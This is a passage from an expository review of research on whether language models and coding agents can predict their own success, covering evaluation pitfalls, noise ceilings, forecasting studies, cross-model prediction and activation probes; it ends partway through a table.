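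That control doesn't work for forecasts made before an attempt, because the model has no earlier work to draw on and a fresh copy given the same task will produce the same forecast, apart from random variation. The useful comparison is with a closely related model, such as the previous version or one that started from the same base and had different final training. If a model predicts its own performance better than another company's model does, but no better than a closely related model does, similarity is the likely explanation. The engineer could still find a forecast based on similarity useful if she has no closely related model available, but it isn't evidence that the agent can inspect itself.

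### What the text gives away

A simpler outside predictor is a classifier given only the text of the question. If a model forecasts a low chance of success on long bug reports that mention several files, and it does usually fail to fix such bugs, then a classifier trained on past reports and their outcomes could learn the same rule.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used text-only classifiers to re-examine experiments in which models seemed to report their own activations. In one experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. This grouping might still follow the sentences' meaning, so Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on numerical representations of the words from before the model had processed them in context. If such a classifier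 can sort the sentences as well as the model does, the model's success is not evidence of privileged access.

They also tried to make the text useless as a clue to the grouping. The original grouping was based on a probe that separated morally wrong actions from acceptable ones. They shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so that it picked out an arbitrary pattern in the activations with no connection to right and wrong. A model with full access to its activations could in principle still report this pattern. But a model that fails to report it might still have access to more useful internal signals, such as whether it remembers a fact, so the failure doesn't rule out self-knowledge.

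Text-only classifiers are better at ruling out private knowledge than at establishing it. A model that beats a classifier trained on 100 bug reports may simply have learned more about software than the classifier could from so few examples. A stronger test would give the task and the agent's record to another capable language model.

Singh and colleagues add that even real privileged access would not amount to introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states *as* its own states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold, and it would often be right. The engineer doesn't need to settle this question, because a reliable warning is just as useful to her whether or not the model is introspecting.

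### Solving the task before forecasting

The comparison is also unfair if a reasoning model works out the repair in its hidden chain of thought before giving its forecast. Its forecast would be more accurate than that of an outsider who only skimmed the bug report, but the advantage would come from the work it had already done rather than from self-knowledge.

Researchers who switch off a model's reasoning for the forecast, as Barkan and colleagues did, can leave it on for the attempt, so that the forecast is still about the model's performance with reasoning. But a model may need some reasoning to make sensible use of what it knows. Researchers can instead give the outsider the same reasoning budget, in line with Song and colleagues' condition that a third party should have equal computation. The outsider might then even be able to run the model on the task and look at the result. A forecast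 that takes as much computation as an attempt is of little use to an owner, who could run the attempt instead.

Explanations have a related problem, because a model may be able to use a reasoning trace that the other model never saw. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore looks separately at the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce reasoning traces.

### How well could anyone predict?

Measured success rates depend partly on luck, which no forecaster can predict. The correlation that a perfect predictor would get with these rates is called the noise ceiling. A seemingly low correlation of 0.35 between predicted and measured success rates might be half the noise ceiling.

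Suppose a model's true accuracy averages 70% across exam subjects, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and researchers test it on 20 questions per subject. The true accuracies have a variance of 0.01, and the random choice of questions adds about another 0.01 to the variance of the measured scores. About half of the variance in the measured scores therefore reflects real differences between subjects, and this share is called the reliability. Someone who knew every true accuracy exactly could expect their predictions to correlate with the measured scores at only about 0.71, the square root of the reliability.

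Blandfort and Pawar estimated ceilings by simulating pairs of repeated measurements from each measured rate and its number of trials, then checking how well the pairs agreed. They left out any combination of model and test with a reliability below 0.5, because a failure to predict mostly random results is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

The ceiling also goes into their estimate of how much a model could know about itself that other models' results don't show. If r is the correlation between a model's results and the average results of other models, and c is the ceiling, then:

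model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

In the exam example, suppose other models' average scores correlate with this model's at 0.50. The model-specific share is then 1 − (0.50 / 0.71)², or about 50%. Without the correction for noise it would be 75%, because luck would be counted as specific to the model. Even the corrected figure is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could explain, because a model may have a weakness of its own that it cannot detect.

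There is also a limit to how well any forecast can predict success on single tasks. If a model has exactly a 60% chance of success on every task, no forecast made in advance can achieve an AUROC above 0.5 except by luck, so a low AUROC would not be evidence against self-knowledge.

### When models succeed on the same questions

Models tend to get the same questions right, which can make an outsider's knowledge of a particular model look much greater than it is. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 30. An outsider who knows only the second model's results, and predicts the same results for the first, will be right about 80 of the 100 questions without knowing anything about the first model.

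Comparing a model's forecasts directly with an outsider's can hide the model's private knowledge. Say the first model has a reliable warning signal for five of the ten questions that it alone gets wrong, and no information about any other question. Used alone, its forecasts have an AUROC of 0.56, while the outsider's have 0.79. The comparison would suggest that the model has no private knowledge, although nobody else could have identified those five questions.

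Ashuach and colleagues tried to solve this problem by scoring predictors only on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In the example, these are the last 20 questions. The outsider who copies the second model's results is wrong about all of them, because the two models' results always differ there. On this subset, the model with the warning signal has an AUROC of 0.75 and the outsider has an AUROC of 0.

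But a forecaster who knew nothing would also win this contest. Giving every question a 60% chance yields an AUROC of 0.5 on any set of questions, which beats the outsider's 0. The outsider is at a disadvantage because the subset consists of exactly the questions on which its evidence supports the wrong prediction.

The handicap in the actual study is less extreme. Ashuach and colleagues trained the outside probes to predict whether the first model would be right, using the second model's activations as it processed the question rather than its results. Those activations contain general information about the question, which may help on any question, but also signs of whether the second model knows the answer. The training set included all the questions, where these signs help because the models usually agree. On the disagreement subset they are misleading, so the more a probe relies on them,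 the worse it will do there, even if the first model has no private knowledge.

Ashuach and colleagues had a good reason not to train the probes on the subset, because the second model's success there always means the first model's failure, and an outside probe could score well just by reversing its signal. They also consider whether the questions in the subset might be harder, but reply that extra difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes lost more accuracy. However, selecting questions on which the second model's result is misleading would also hurt the outside probes more. Their reply therefore doesn't rule out this handicap, although the handicap doesn't prove that the advantage they measured is false.

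It is a mistake to choose questions by the outcome that the forecasters are trying to predict. Nelson and colleagues avoided this by matching questions on how hard they were for other people, which an outsider could know in advance. Using a disagreement subset makes the mistake, because whether a question belongs to it depends on whether the first model gets that question right, which nobody can know beforehand.

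A better analysis keeps all 100 questions and groups them only by whether the second model answered correctly. Of the 60 questions the second model got right, the first model got 50 right and 10 wrong. Of the 40 the second model got wrong, the first got 10 right and 30 wrong. Within each group, the outsider has no further information to rank the questions, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. A forecaster needs additional information to do better.

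The two-predictor test does the same thing in one step. The outsider's best forecast is 83% when the second model was right (50 out of 60) and 25% when it was wrong (10 out of 40). The last column of the table shows the Brier score after adding each forecaster's information to the second model's results.

| Forecaster | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, disagreement subset | Brier score alone | Brier score with second model's results |
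|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's results | 0.79 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Constant 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.158 |
| Warning signal for five questions | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.221 | 0.120 |

The constant forecast contributes nothing and the warning signal lowers the error by 0.038, so this test finds the hidden knowledge without rewarding ignorance.

It can still give a model too much credit, since the five questions might just have ambiguous wording that any careful reader would notice. Blandfort and Pawar make this point about their own version of the test, which measures how well a self-prediction tracks behaviour after removing what other models' average results explain. They call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for self-knowledge. To deal with the problem, researchers can ask other models to forecast the first model's success and include those forecasts on the outsider's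 side:

log-odds of success = a + b × (outside forecast) + c × (other models' forecasts) + d × (self-forecast)

If the last term reduces the error on new tasks, they can conclude that the self-forecast contains private information.

Noise in the outside forecast can still make public information look like private self-knowledge. If the outside forecast is based on the results of only three other models, it measures difficulty poorly, and a self-forecast that reflects only difficulty will improve it. Researchers can check for this by adding results from more models. If the self-forecast's contribution keeps shrinking as they do, it was probably public information that the original outside forecast had measured badly.

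## How accurate are models when they forecast their own success?

### Training a model to predict what it knows

An early measure of self-forecasting in language models was P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer each of a large set of trivia questions 30 times. They then added an output to each model and trained the whole model so that this output would predict, from the question alone, the share of the 30 answers that were right. If 20 were right, the target was 67%.

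The extra output is a number, so the model never puts its forecast into words. This makes P(IK) closer to a probe than to the engineer's question to her agent. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model reply with a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains on new kinds of question.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The table shows the AUROCs on other tasks, first for a model trained only on trivia and then for one trained on every task in the table except the maths word problems.

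| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model trained only on trivia could still partly predict its own success on other tasks, but its calibration mostly didn't carry over. It was usually underconfident, and on story completion it gave low scores to nearly everything.

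These AUROCs would be lower if the model had answered each question only once. Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right, which removes most of the effect of luck. Studies of coding agents usually score each forecast against one attempt, so the highest AUROC they can reach is lower.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. The increase was sensible, but anyone who saw the article would also have raised their forecast of the model's success.

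### Forecasts before the attempt

More recent studies ask the model directly, with no special training. Barkan and colleagues showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model for its chance of solving each task in a single attempt, told it not to solve the task yet, and warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks separately.

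Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, although most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. The more capable Llama and GPT models were neither less overconfident nor better at ranking. The more capable Claude models did better on both measures, but most Claude models still ranked tasks less accurately than several Llama and GPT models did.

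The gap between a model's forecasts and its results can shrink because the model completes more tasks, even if it is no better at predicting which ones it will complete. A model that forecasts a 90% chance of success every time is 50 points overconfident if it completes 40% of its tasks, but only 20 points overconfident if it completes 70%. The rise in AUROC among the Claude models is better evidence that their forecasts improved, because completing more tasks doesn't raise AUROC by itself.

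Kaddour and colleagues studied longer tasks, using the same 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks that gave the engineer's base rate. A separate agent built on the same model made the forecasts. It could read the existing code but not change or run it. After the coding agent finished, another copy of the model reviewed the result and estimated the chance that it was correct. A third copy did the same but was told to look for bugs first.

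| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after a normal review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after a normal review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
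| Brier score before the attempt | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score of a constant base rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The engineer's agent was the one with the 35% success rate. Its average forecast was 70%, so the 72% it gave for her login bug was typical and didn't suggest that the bug was easier than most. She would have done better to use the base rate, and so would the owners of the other two agents. Gemini's forecasts were so close to 100% that they barely distinguished one task from another.

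The rankings are also less certain than the table suggests. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC before the attempt runs from 0.50 to 0.75, and Claude's runs from 0.49 to 0.78. After the normal review, the intervals are 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. With only 22 to 35 successes per agent, the study can show that the agents were overconfident, but not how well they ranked the tasks or whether they ranked them better than chance.

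### Estimates during the work

An agent might predict its success better after starting a task, because it has seen the code and tried some approaches. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task. The models estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting their work. The researchers told the models that they were being tested on the accuracy of these estimates, not on solving the tasks.

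The final estimates had a significantly higher AUROC than the first ones for only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. The Claude Sonnet models got better at ranking tasks in the early steps, then became worse than they had been at the start. They quickly became confident about the tasks they would complete, but their confidence about the tasks they would fail slowly caught up. Models that used reasoning did no better than the others.

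Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell as a coding agent's work progressed. They had a copy of the model read the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete and estimate the agent's chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, which is below its actual success rate of 27%. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%. These declines were almost no help in predicting which tasks would fail, because confidence fell by about as much on the successful ones.

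The two studies used different tasks and models, so it is hard to say why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues questioned a copy reading an unfinished record of an attempt it had not made. In both studies, though, confidence could change a lot without much improvement in ranking.

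### Why the finished code may not help

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who sees a proposed fix is swayed by how plausible it looks and stops thinking about how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the fix needed the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on, and that name was hard to find without outside documentation. The fix failed, though the reviewer of the finished code had given it an 82% chance because the logic seemed sound.

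Language models are good at writing code that looks right, so a model's mistakes may also look right to another copy of the same model. But simple favouritism towards its own work doesn't explain the results. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own fixes 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of fixes.

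Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates, sometimes for good reason. In one task on the book catalogue Open Library, the proposed fix was a one-line change that added a field to a list. The normal reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further and noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the results. It estimated 25%, and the fix failed.

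Still, an instruction to find faults could make a model more pessimistic about everything, which would improve an overconfident model's calibration without helping it tell good work from bad. This happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on fixes that worked and 12 points on fixes that didn't. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working fixes and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failed fixes suggest that these two models found real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by statistically correcting the ordinary reviews, without a bug hunt. The bug hunt also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

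### Newer agents

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, with two models small enough to run on a personal computer. The tasks were command-line jobs such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone. The forecasts in the table are the models' success rates plus the average overconfidence reported in the paper.

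| | TBLite: success | TBLite: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, by 13 points on the easier set (TBLite) and 15 on the harder one, mainly because it was better at the tasks. On TBLite, its success rate was 31 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its forecasts were only six points higher.

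All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set by nearly as much as their success rates fell. Their forecasts were too high for both sets but reflected the difference in difficulty. An outsider who read the tasks might well have noticed that difference too.

On single tasks, the forecasts could be reasonable or badly wrong. Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success on a task that it completed once in 32 attempts. On another task, it forecast 88% and failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2 also forecast 88% for the second task and succeeded 26 times.

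GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, compared with 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models. Forecasting GLM-5.2's overall success rate for every task would have scored 0.20 or lower. So even the best forecaster of the three did no better than a constant forecast, as with the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

### Forecasting experiments

Agents did beat a base rate when forecasting the results of scientific experiments in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026). Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. Each proposal named a measurement and a threshold, and the agent forecast whether the result would pass that threshold. Other agents then ran the experiments, 37% of which passed.

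The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 a forecaster would have scored by using the pass rate from the other six papers. Some of this advantage came from differences between the models, because some set stricter thresholds than others. GPT-6 Astra's experiments passed 20% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1's passed 55%. A forecaster who knew each model's pass rate and used it for all of that model's experiments would have scored about 0.22. Five of the six models still scored better than a constant forecast of their own pass rate. The exception, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.251, compared with 0.21 for the constant forecast.

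Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident, giving lower probabilities than the rates at which their experiments passed, while the other four models were overconfident.

Kanke also gave each paper and its proposed experiments to a fresh copy of the model that had written them. The copy had no access to the agent's reasoning, its searches or the paper's code. Its forecasts were about as good as the agent's, whose Brier score was 0.006 lower (95% interval from 0.021 lower to 0.009 higher). The copy has the same weights, so this comparison can't detect self-knowledge that the model has in every conversation. It suggests that the agent learned little of use for forecasting while designing the experiments. Kanke notes that the study's design may have contributed to this result, because each proposal had to be complete enough for a different agent to carry out. Anything important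 that the agent had learned was probably in the text that the copy read.

These are also not quite self-forecasts, because whether an experiment passes depends more on how language models and algorithms behave, and on where the agent set the threshold, than on the agent's own skill. In one case, four agents proposed much the same test, and all four results supported the idea behind it. The three agents that had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points passed, while the fourth, which had set it at 8 points, failed. An agent that predicts experiments well can still be bad at predicting whether it will fix a bug.

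### Confidence in action

A stated percentage might reflect how people in the model's training data usually talk about confidence, rather than what the model would act on. Barkan and colleagues found some evidence against this, as models largely followed their stated forecasts when they could accept or decline paid tasks. But a more direct approach is to ignore models' stated confidence and watch what they do.

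*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models through their choices rather than their stated probabilities. Ackerman borrowed this approach from research on animals, which can skip a difficult trial but can't report a probability. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, trying to get as many right answers for the team as possible. The prompt includes earlier questions with the teammate's results, so the model can judge how good the teammate is. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he knew which ones it could answer. A model that knows its own limits should answer those and delegate the rest.

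He tested 17 models on hard science questions and obscure facts, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. To separate self-knowledge from visible signs of difficulty, he measured how strongly a model's decision to answer correlated with its earlier correctness, controlling for features such as the question's topic and length. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

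Many models still had a positive correlation, but the highest was about 0.3. A model that knew half the answers would have that correlation if it kept 65% of the questions it knew and 35% of the ones it didn't. Few models had a clear correlation on all four question sets. Newer models tended to do better, and the newest in the study were from 2025, so current models may do better still.

Decisions correlated more strongly with the model's earlier uncertainty, measured by how evenly it had spread its probability over the possible answers. This correlation reached almost 0.5. The probabilities that models gave to their chosen answers predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75. These results suggest that some models had an internal signal of confidence and used it, but that the signal was a weak guide to whether they were right.

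The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more often when a factual question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Some were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate that had been right every time. By contrast, an earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated far too much. In the later study, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever made its team more accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

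Declining to answer is a more familiar way of acting on low confidence. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test penalizes wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort setting. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The September and November figures aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October.

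Even leading models often answer when they would do better to abstain. But the rate mostly measures how willing a model is to guess. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses at 59% of the other 40 gives about 24 wrong answers and abstains on 16 questions. The rate doesn't show whether it would have got any of those 16 right, which we would need to know to judge its self-knowledge. A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably abstains on almost everything.

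### What an AUROC above 0.5 leaves open

Most of these models can rank tasks somewhat better than chance, but that takes very little information. Suppose the engineer divides the 100 tasks into two equal groups, those that sound small and those that sound large, and her agent completes 46% of the first group and 24% of the second. Its overall success rate is 35%, and forecasts based only on her two groups would have an AUROC of 0.62. GPT-5.2-Codex had the same AUROC when it forecast its own success on those tasks, so its forecasts may have drawn on information about its own abilities or only on how small each task sounded.

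A much higher AUROC wouldn't be conclusive either. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia model reached 0.864, but they note that it could have been learning how hard each question is in general instead of whether it could answer correctly.

Ackerman's results are harder to explain this way because he controlled for several public cues, but he could control only for the cues he had measured. Any reader might guess from an unfamiliar name that a short question is hard, for example, even if the question's length and topic don't suggest it. Ackerman acknowledges that such cues may remain, and he found that the ones he measured often predicted the models' decisions at least as well as their actual knowledge did.

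Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different data. Each model gave higher forecasts to the questions that only it got right than to those that only the other got right, but the difference was only about six percentage points. Difficulty that all models share can't explain this difference.

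## Does a model predict its own correctness better than another model can?

Kadavath and colleagues' comparison suggests that models may have some private self-knowledge, but each of their two models forecast only its own results. A stricter test would compare each model's forecasts with another model's forecasts of the same results. Xiao and colleagues ran such a test and found that models predicted their own correctness almost no better than other models did. Ashuach and colleagues replied that models do have an advantage on questions of fact, but that ordinary scoring masks it.

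### Two models predict each other

Xiao and colleagues had Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. They then trained copies of each model on about 10,000 of the graded results to predict both its own correctness and the other model's. Each copy was asked whether a named model would be right, and the probability it gave to "yes" rather than "no" was its forecast. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in another it also saw the answer. The table shows the results on about 3,500 new questions.

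| | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama predicts Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize the accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%, but Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always replied "yes" would have been about as accurate. The AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.753 are better evidence, and they are also nearly equal.

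The test is fairer when the answers are hidden. When they were visible, Qwen predicted Llama's results much better than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model on this exam, so it could often grade Llama's answers instead of predicting whether they would be right. The effect was even larger among Google's Gemma 3 models. The model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) correctly judged 83.1% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, while the smaller model correctly judged only 68.7% of its own.

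If the predictor sees only the question and not the other model's answer, it has to estimate how likely that model is to get the question right. The engineer wants the same kind of estimate from her agent before it starts. A stronger model may still predict better, because it can detect a trap in the question that a weaker one misses.

Averaging over both directions removes most of that advantage. In the question-only version, Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's when predicting Qwen's correctness and 0.006 higher when predicting Llama's, so the average advantage of predicting oneself was about 0.01. For two pairs of smaller models, the average was 0.005 and 0.009. All three averages are positive but small, so any private self-knowledge these models had improved their predictions very little. With 3,500 questions, each AUROC is also uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction.

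Xiao and colleagues compared how well five untrained models predicted their own and each other's correctness. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, beating each model's predictions of itself by 0.10 to 0.21. It also predicted all three better than it predicted itself. Which model made the predictions mattered far more than whether it was predicting itself.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports a similar result for untrained models on six benchmarks. On each benchmark, a typical model gave a yes-or-no judgement of confidence 20 times, and the share of "yes" replies served as its forecast. The average of one judgement from every model predicted that model's correctness better on five benchmarks and about equally well on the sixth. Part of the group's advantage probably comes from averaging across models, which reduces the effect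 of each model's lasting quirks, while asking one model 20 times reduces only its random variation. Combining the model's own forecast with the group's might still have improved on the group's alone.

### Learning from eight models' results

If models have no special skill at predicting themselves, a predictor might do better by learning from many models' records. Xiao and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's answers, and kept the total amount of training equal.

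The shared predictor did better than the separate ones for all eight models. Its average accuracy was 82.9%, against 80.7%, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It predicted Qwen3-8B's results better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on those results (0.867 against 0.835). For Llama3-70B, the shared predictor had an AUROC of 0.849, against 0.584 for the model's own untrained confidence in its answers.

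The predictor also worked for models it wasn't trained on. For Phi-3-mini, it did better than a predictor trained specifically on that model (0.876 against 0.853), and for Qwen3-32B, it did as well as a predictor trained on Qwen3-32B.

The shared predictor worked less well on new questions than on new models. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did. But as with the overconfident Model C, the percentages were less reliable than the ranking. The calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA predictor. Correcting the percentages with results from 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

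In most of these results, the shared predictor saw the answers, so it was marking them. In a version that saw only the letter the model had chosen, hiding the model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so the predictor relied mainly on its own knowledge of the subject rather than on facts about the particular model. When it saw no answers, training it on many models instead of one still raised accuracy by about two percentage points. That smaller gain is the relevant one for a forecast made before an attempt, and it suggests that a model's owner can learn something from other models' failures.

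### Signals before the answer

Xiao and colleagues tested what models can say after training. A probe might find information in the activations that never affects a model's reply.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast whether six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, would answer questions correctly. They recorded each model's activations after it had processed a question but before it began to answer. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then drew a line through the two averages. The position of a new question's activations along this line gave the forecast.

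They found the line with TriviaQA and tried it on other sets of questions. They compared it with the confidence each model stated when asked, and with an assessor that had only an OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question's text. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Questions | Assessor | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
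| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The assessor beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe did better on the new factual questions in almost every case. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about a model's own abilities that the question's text doesn't provide.

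The comparison doesn't establish that this information is private, because another language model's activations might have worked just as well on the new questions. The assessor was also a weak outside predictor. It did worse than guessing on arithmetic, even though an outsider can tell that some sums are harder than others. When Mistral 7B gave people's birth years, the correct answers with the highest probe scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, whose birth years an outsider would have expected it to know.

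None of the three methods predicted success on the word problems well. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did better on mathematics because they were trained on it. The study used about 4,000 problems from an American school competition with available student results. Probes on a model's activations predicted the problems' difficulty for students more accurately (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Yet for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did.

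The paper therefore describes the signal as a "model-specific" notion of difficulty, meaning one that differs from human difficulty. The paper compares the probes with human scores and simple features of the text, but not with probes on another model's activations. The results would look the same if some problems were easy for students but hard for language models in general.

The signal also became harder to read when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B's success rate across several sets of maths problems rose from 86.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 92.0% at its highest, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information was still there but harder to extract. Longer reasoning may also leave more of the outcome to be decided after the probe takes its reading.

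For programming problems, a probe on the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B predicted the model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.91, but a classifier that used only the words in the problem reached 0.86.

These signals can be useful even if they are public. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used probes to choose which of several models should attempt each problem, weighing each model's chance of success against its cost. On one set of maths problems, this method matched the accuracy of the best single model at about 70% lower cost.

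### How much is in the question?

A question alone can provide considerable information about whether a particular model will answer it correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) processed questions with a text-encoding model about 350 times smaller than Llama-3-8B, which can recognize a question's topic and form but contains little factual knowledge. A classifier using only the small model's representation of each question predicted Llama's correctness with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of questions.

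It could do this because some kinds of question were much easier than others. On one set, Llama answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but 40% of those that asked for a number. Faulty answer keys also made its score easier to predict. One set accepts only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn that answers about people's fields are often marked wrong without learning anything about what Llama knows.

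Seo and colleagues then trained classifiers on Llama's activations. On the set with the Bernoulli question, these reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the small text-only classifier, so most of the predictive power was already available from the question. When the test questions came from subject areas missing from the training data, the text-only classifier fell to 0.58 and the activation classifier to 0.70. Both had relied on shortcuts, but the activations now contributed more. As in other comparisons with text-only classifiers, some of the difference probably comes from Llama reading the questions better, not from self-knowledge.

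*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a stronger comparison, which included the broad category of each question. Adding activations made predictions of correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions. Both changes were small enough to be noise. The paper argues that we shouldn't expect activations to track correctness reliably, because whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model.

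### Confident mistakes

A model's activations might show whether it remembers something but not whether the memory is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements.

Some mistakes happen because a model lacks the relevant information. A model may name a city to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" even if it has no information about her. Other mistakes come from a strong but misleading association. A model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training data.

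Cheang and colleagues separated these cases by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They classed a mistake as driven by association if the block changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. Llama made 1,406 mistakes driven by association and 7,381 other mistakes. They then tested how well different signals distinguished each kind of mistake from correct answers.

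| Signal, for Llama | Nothing to recall | Misleading association |
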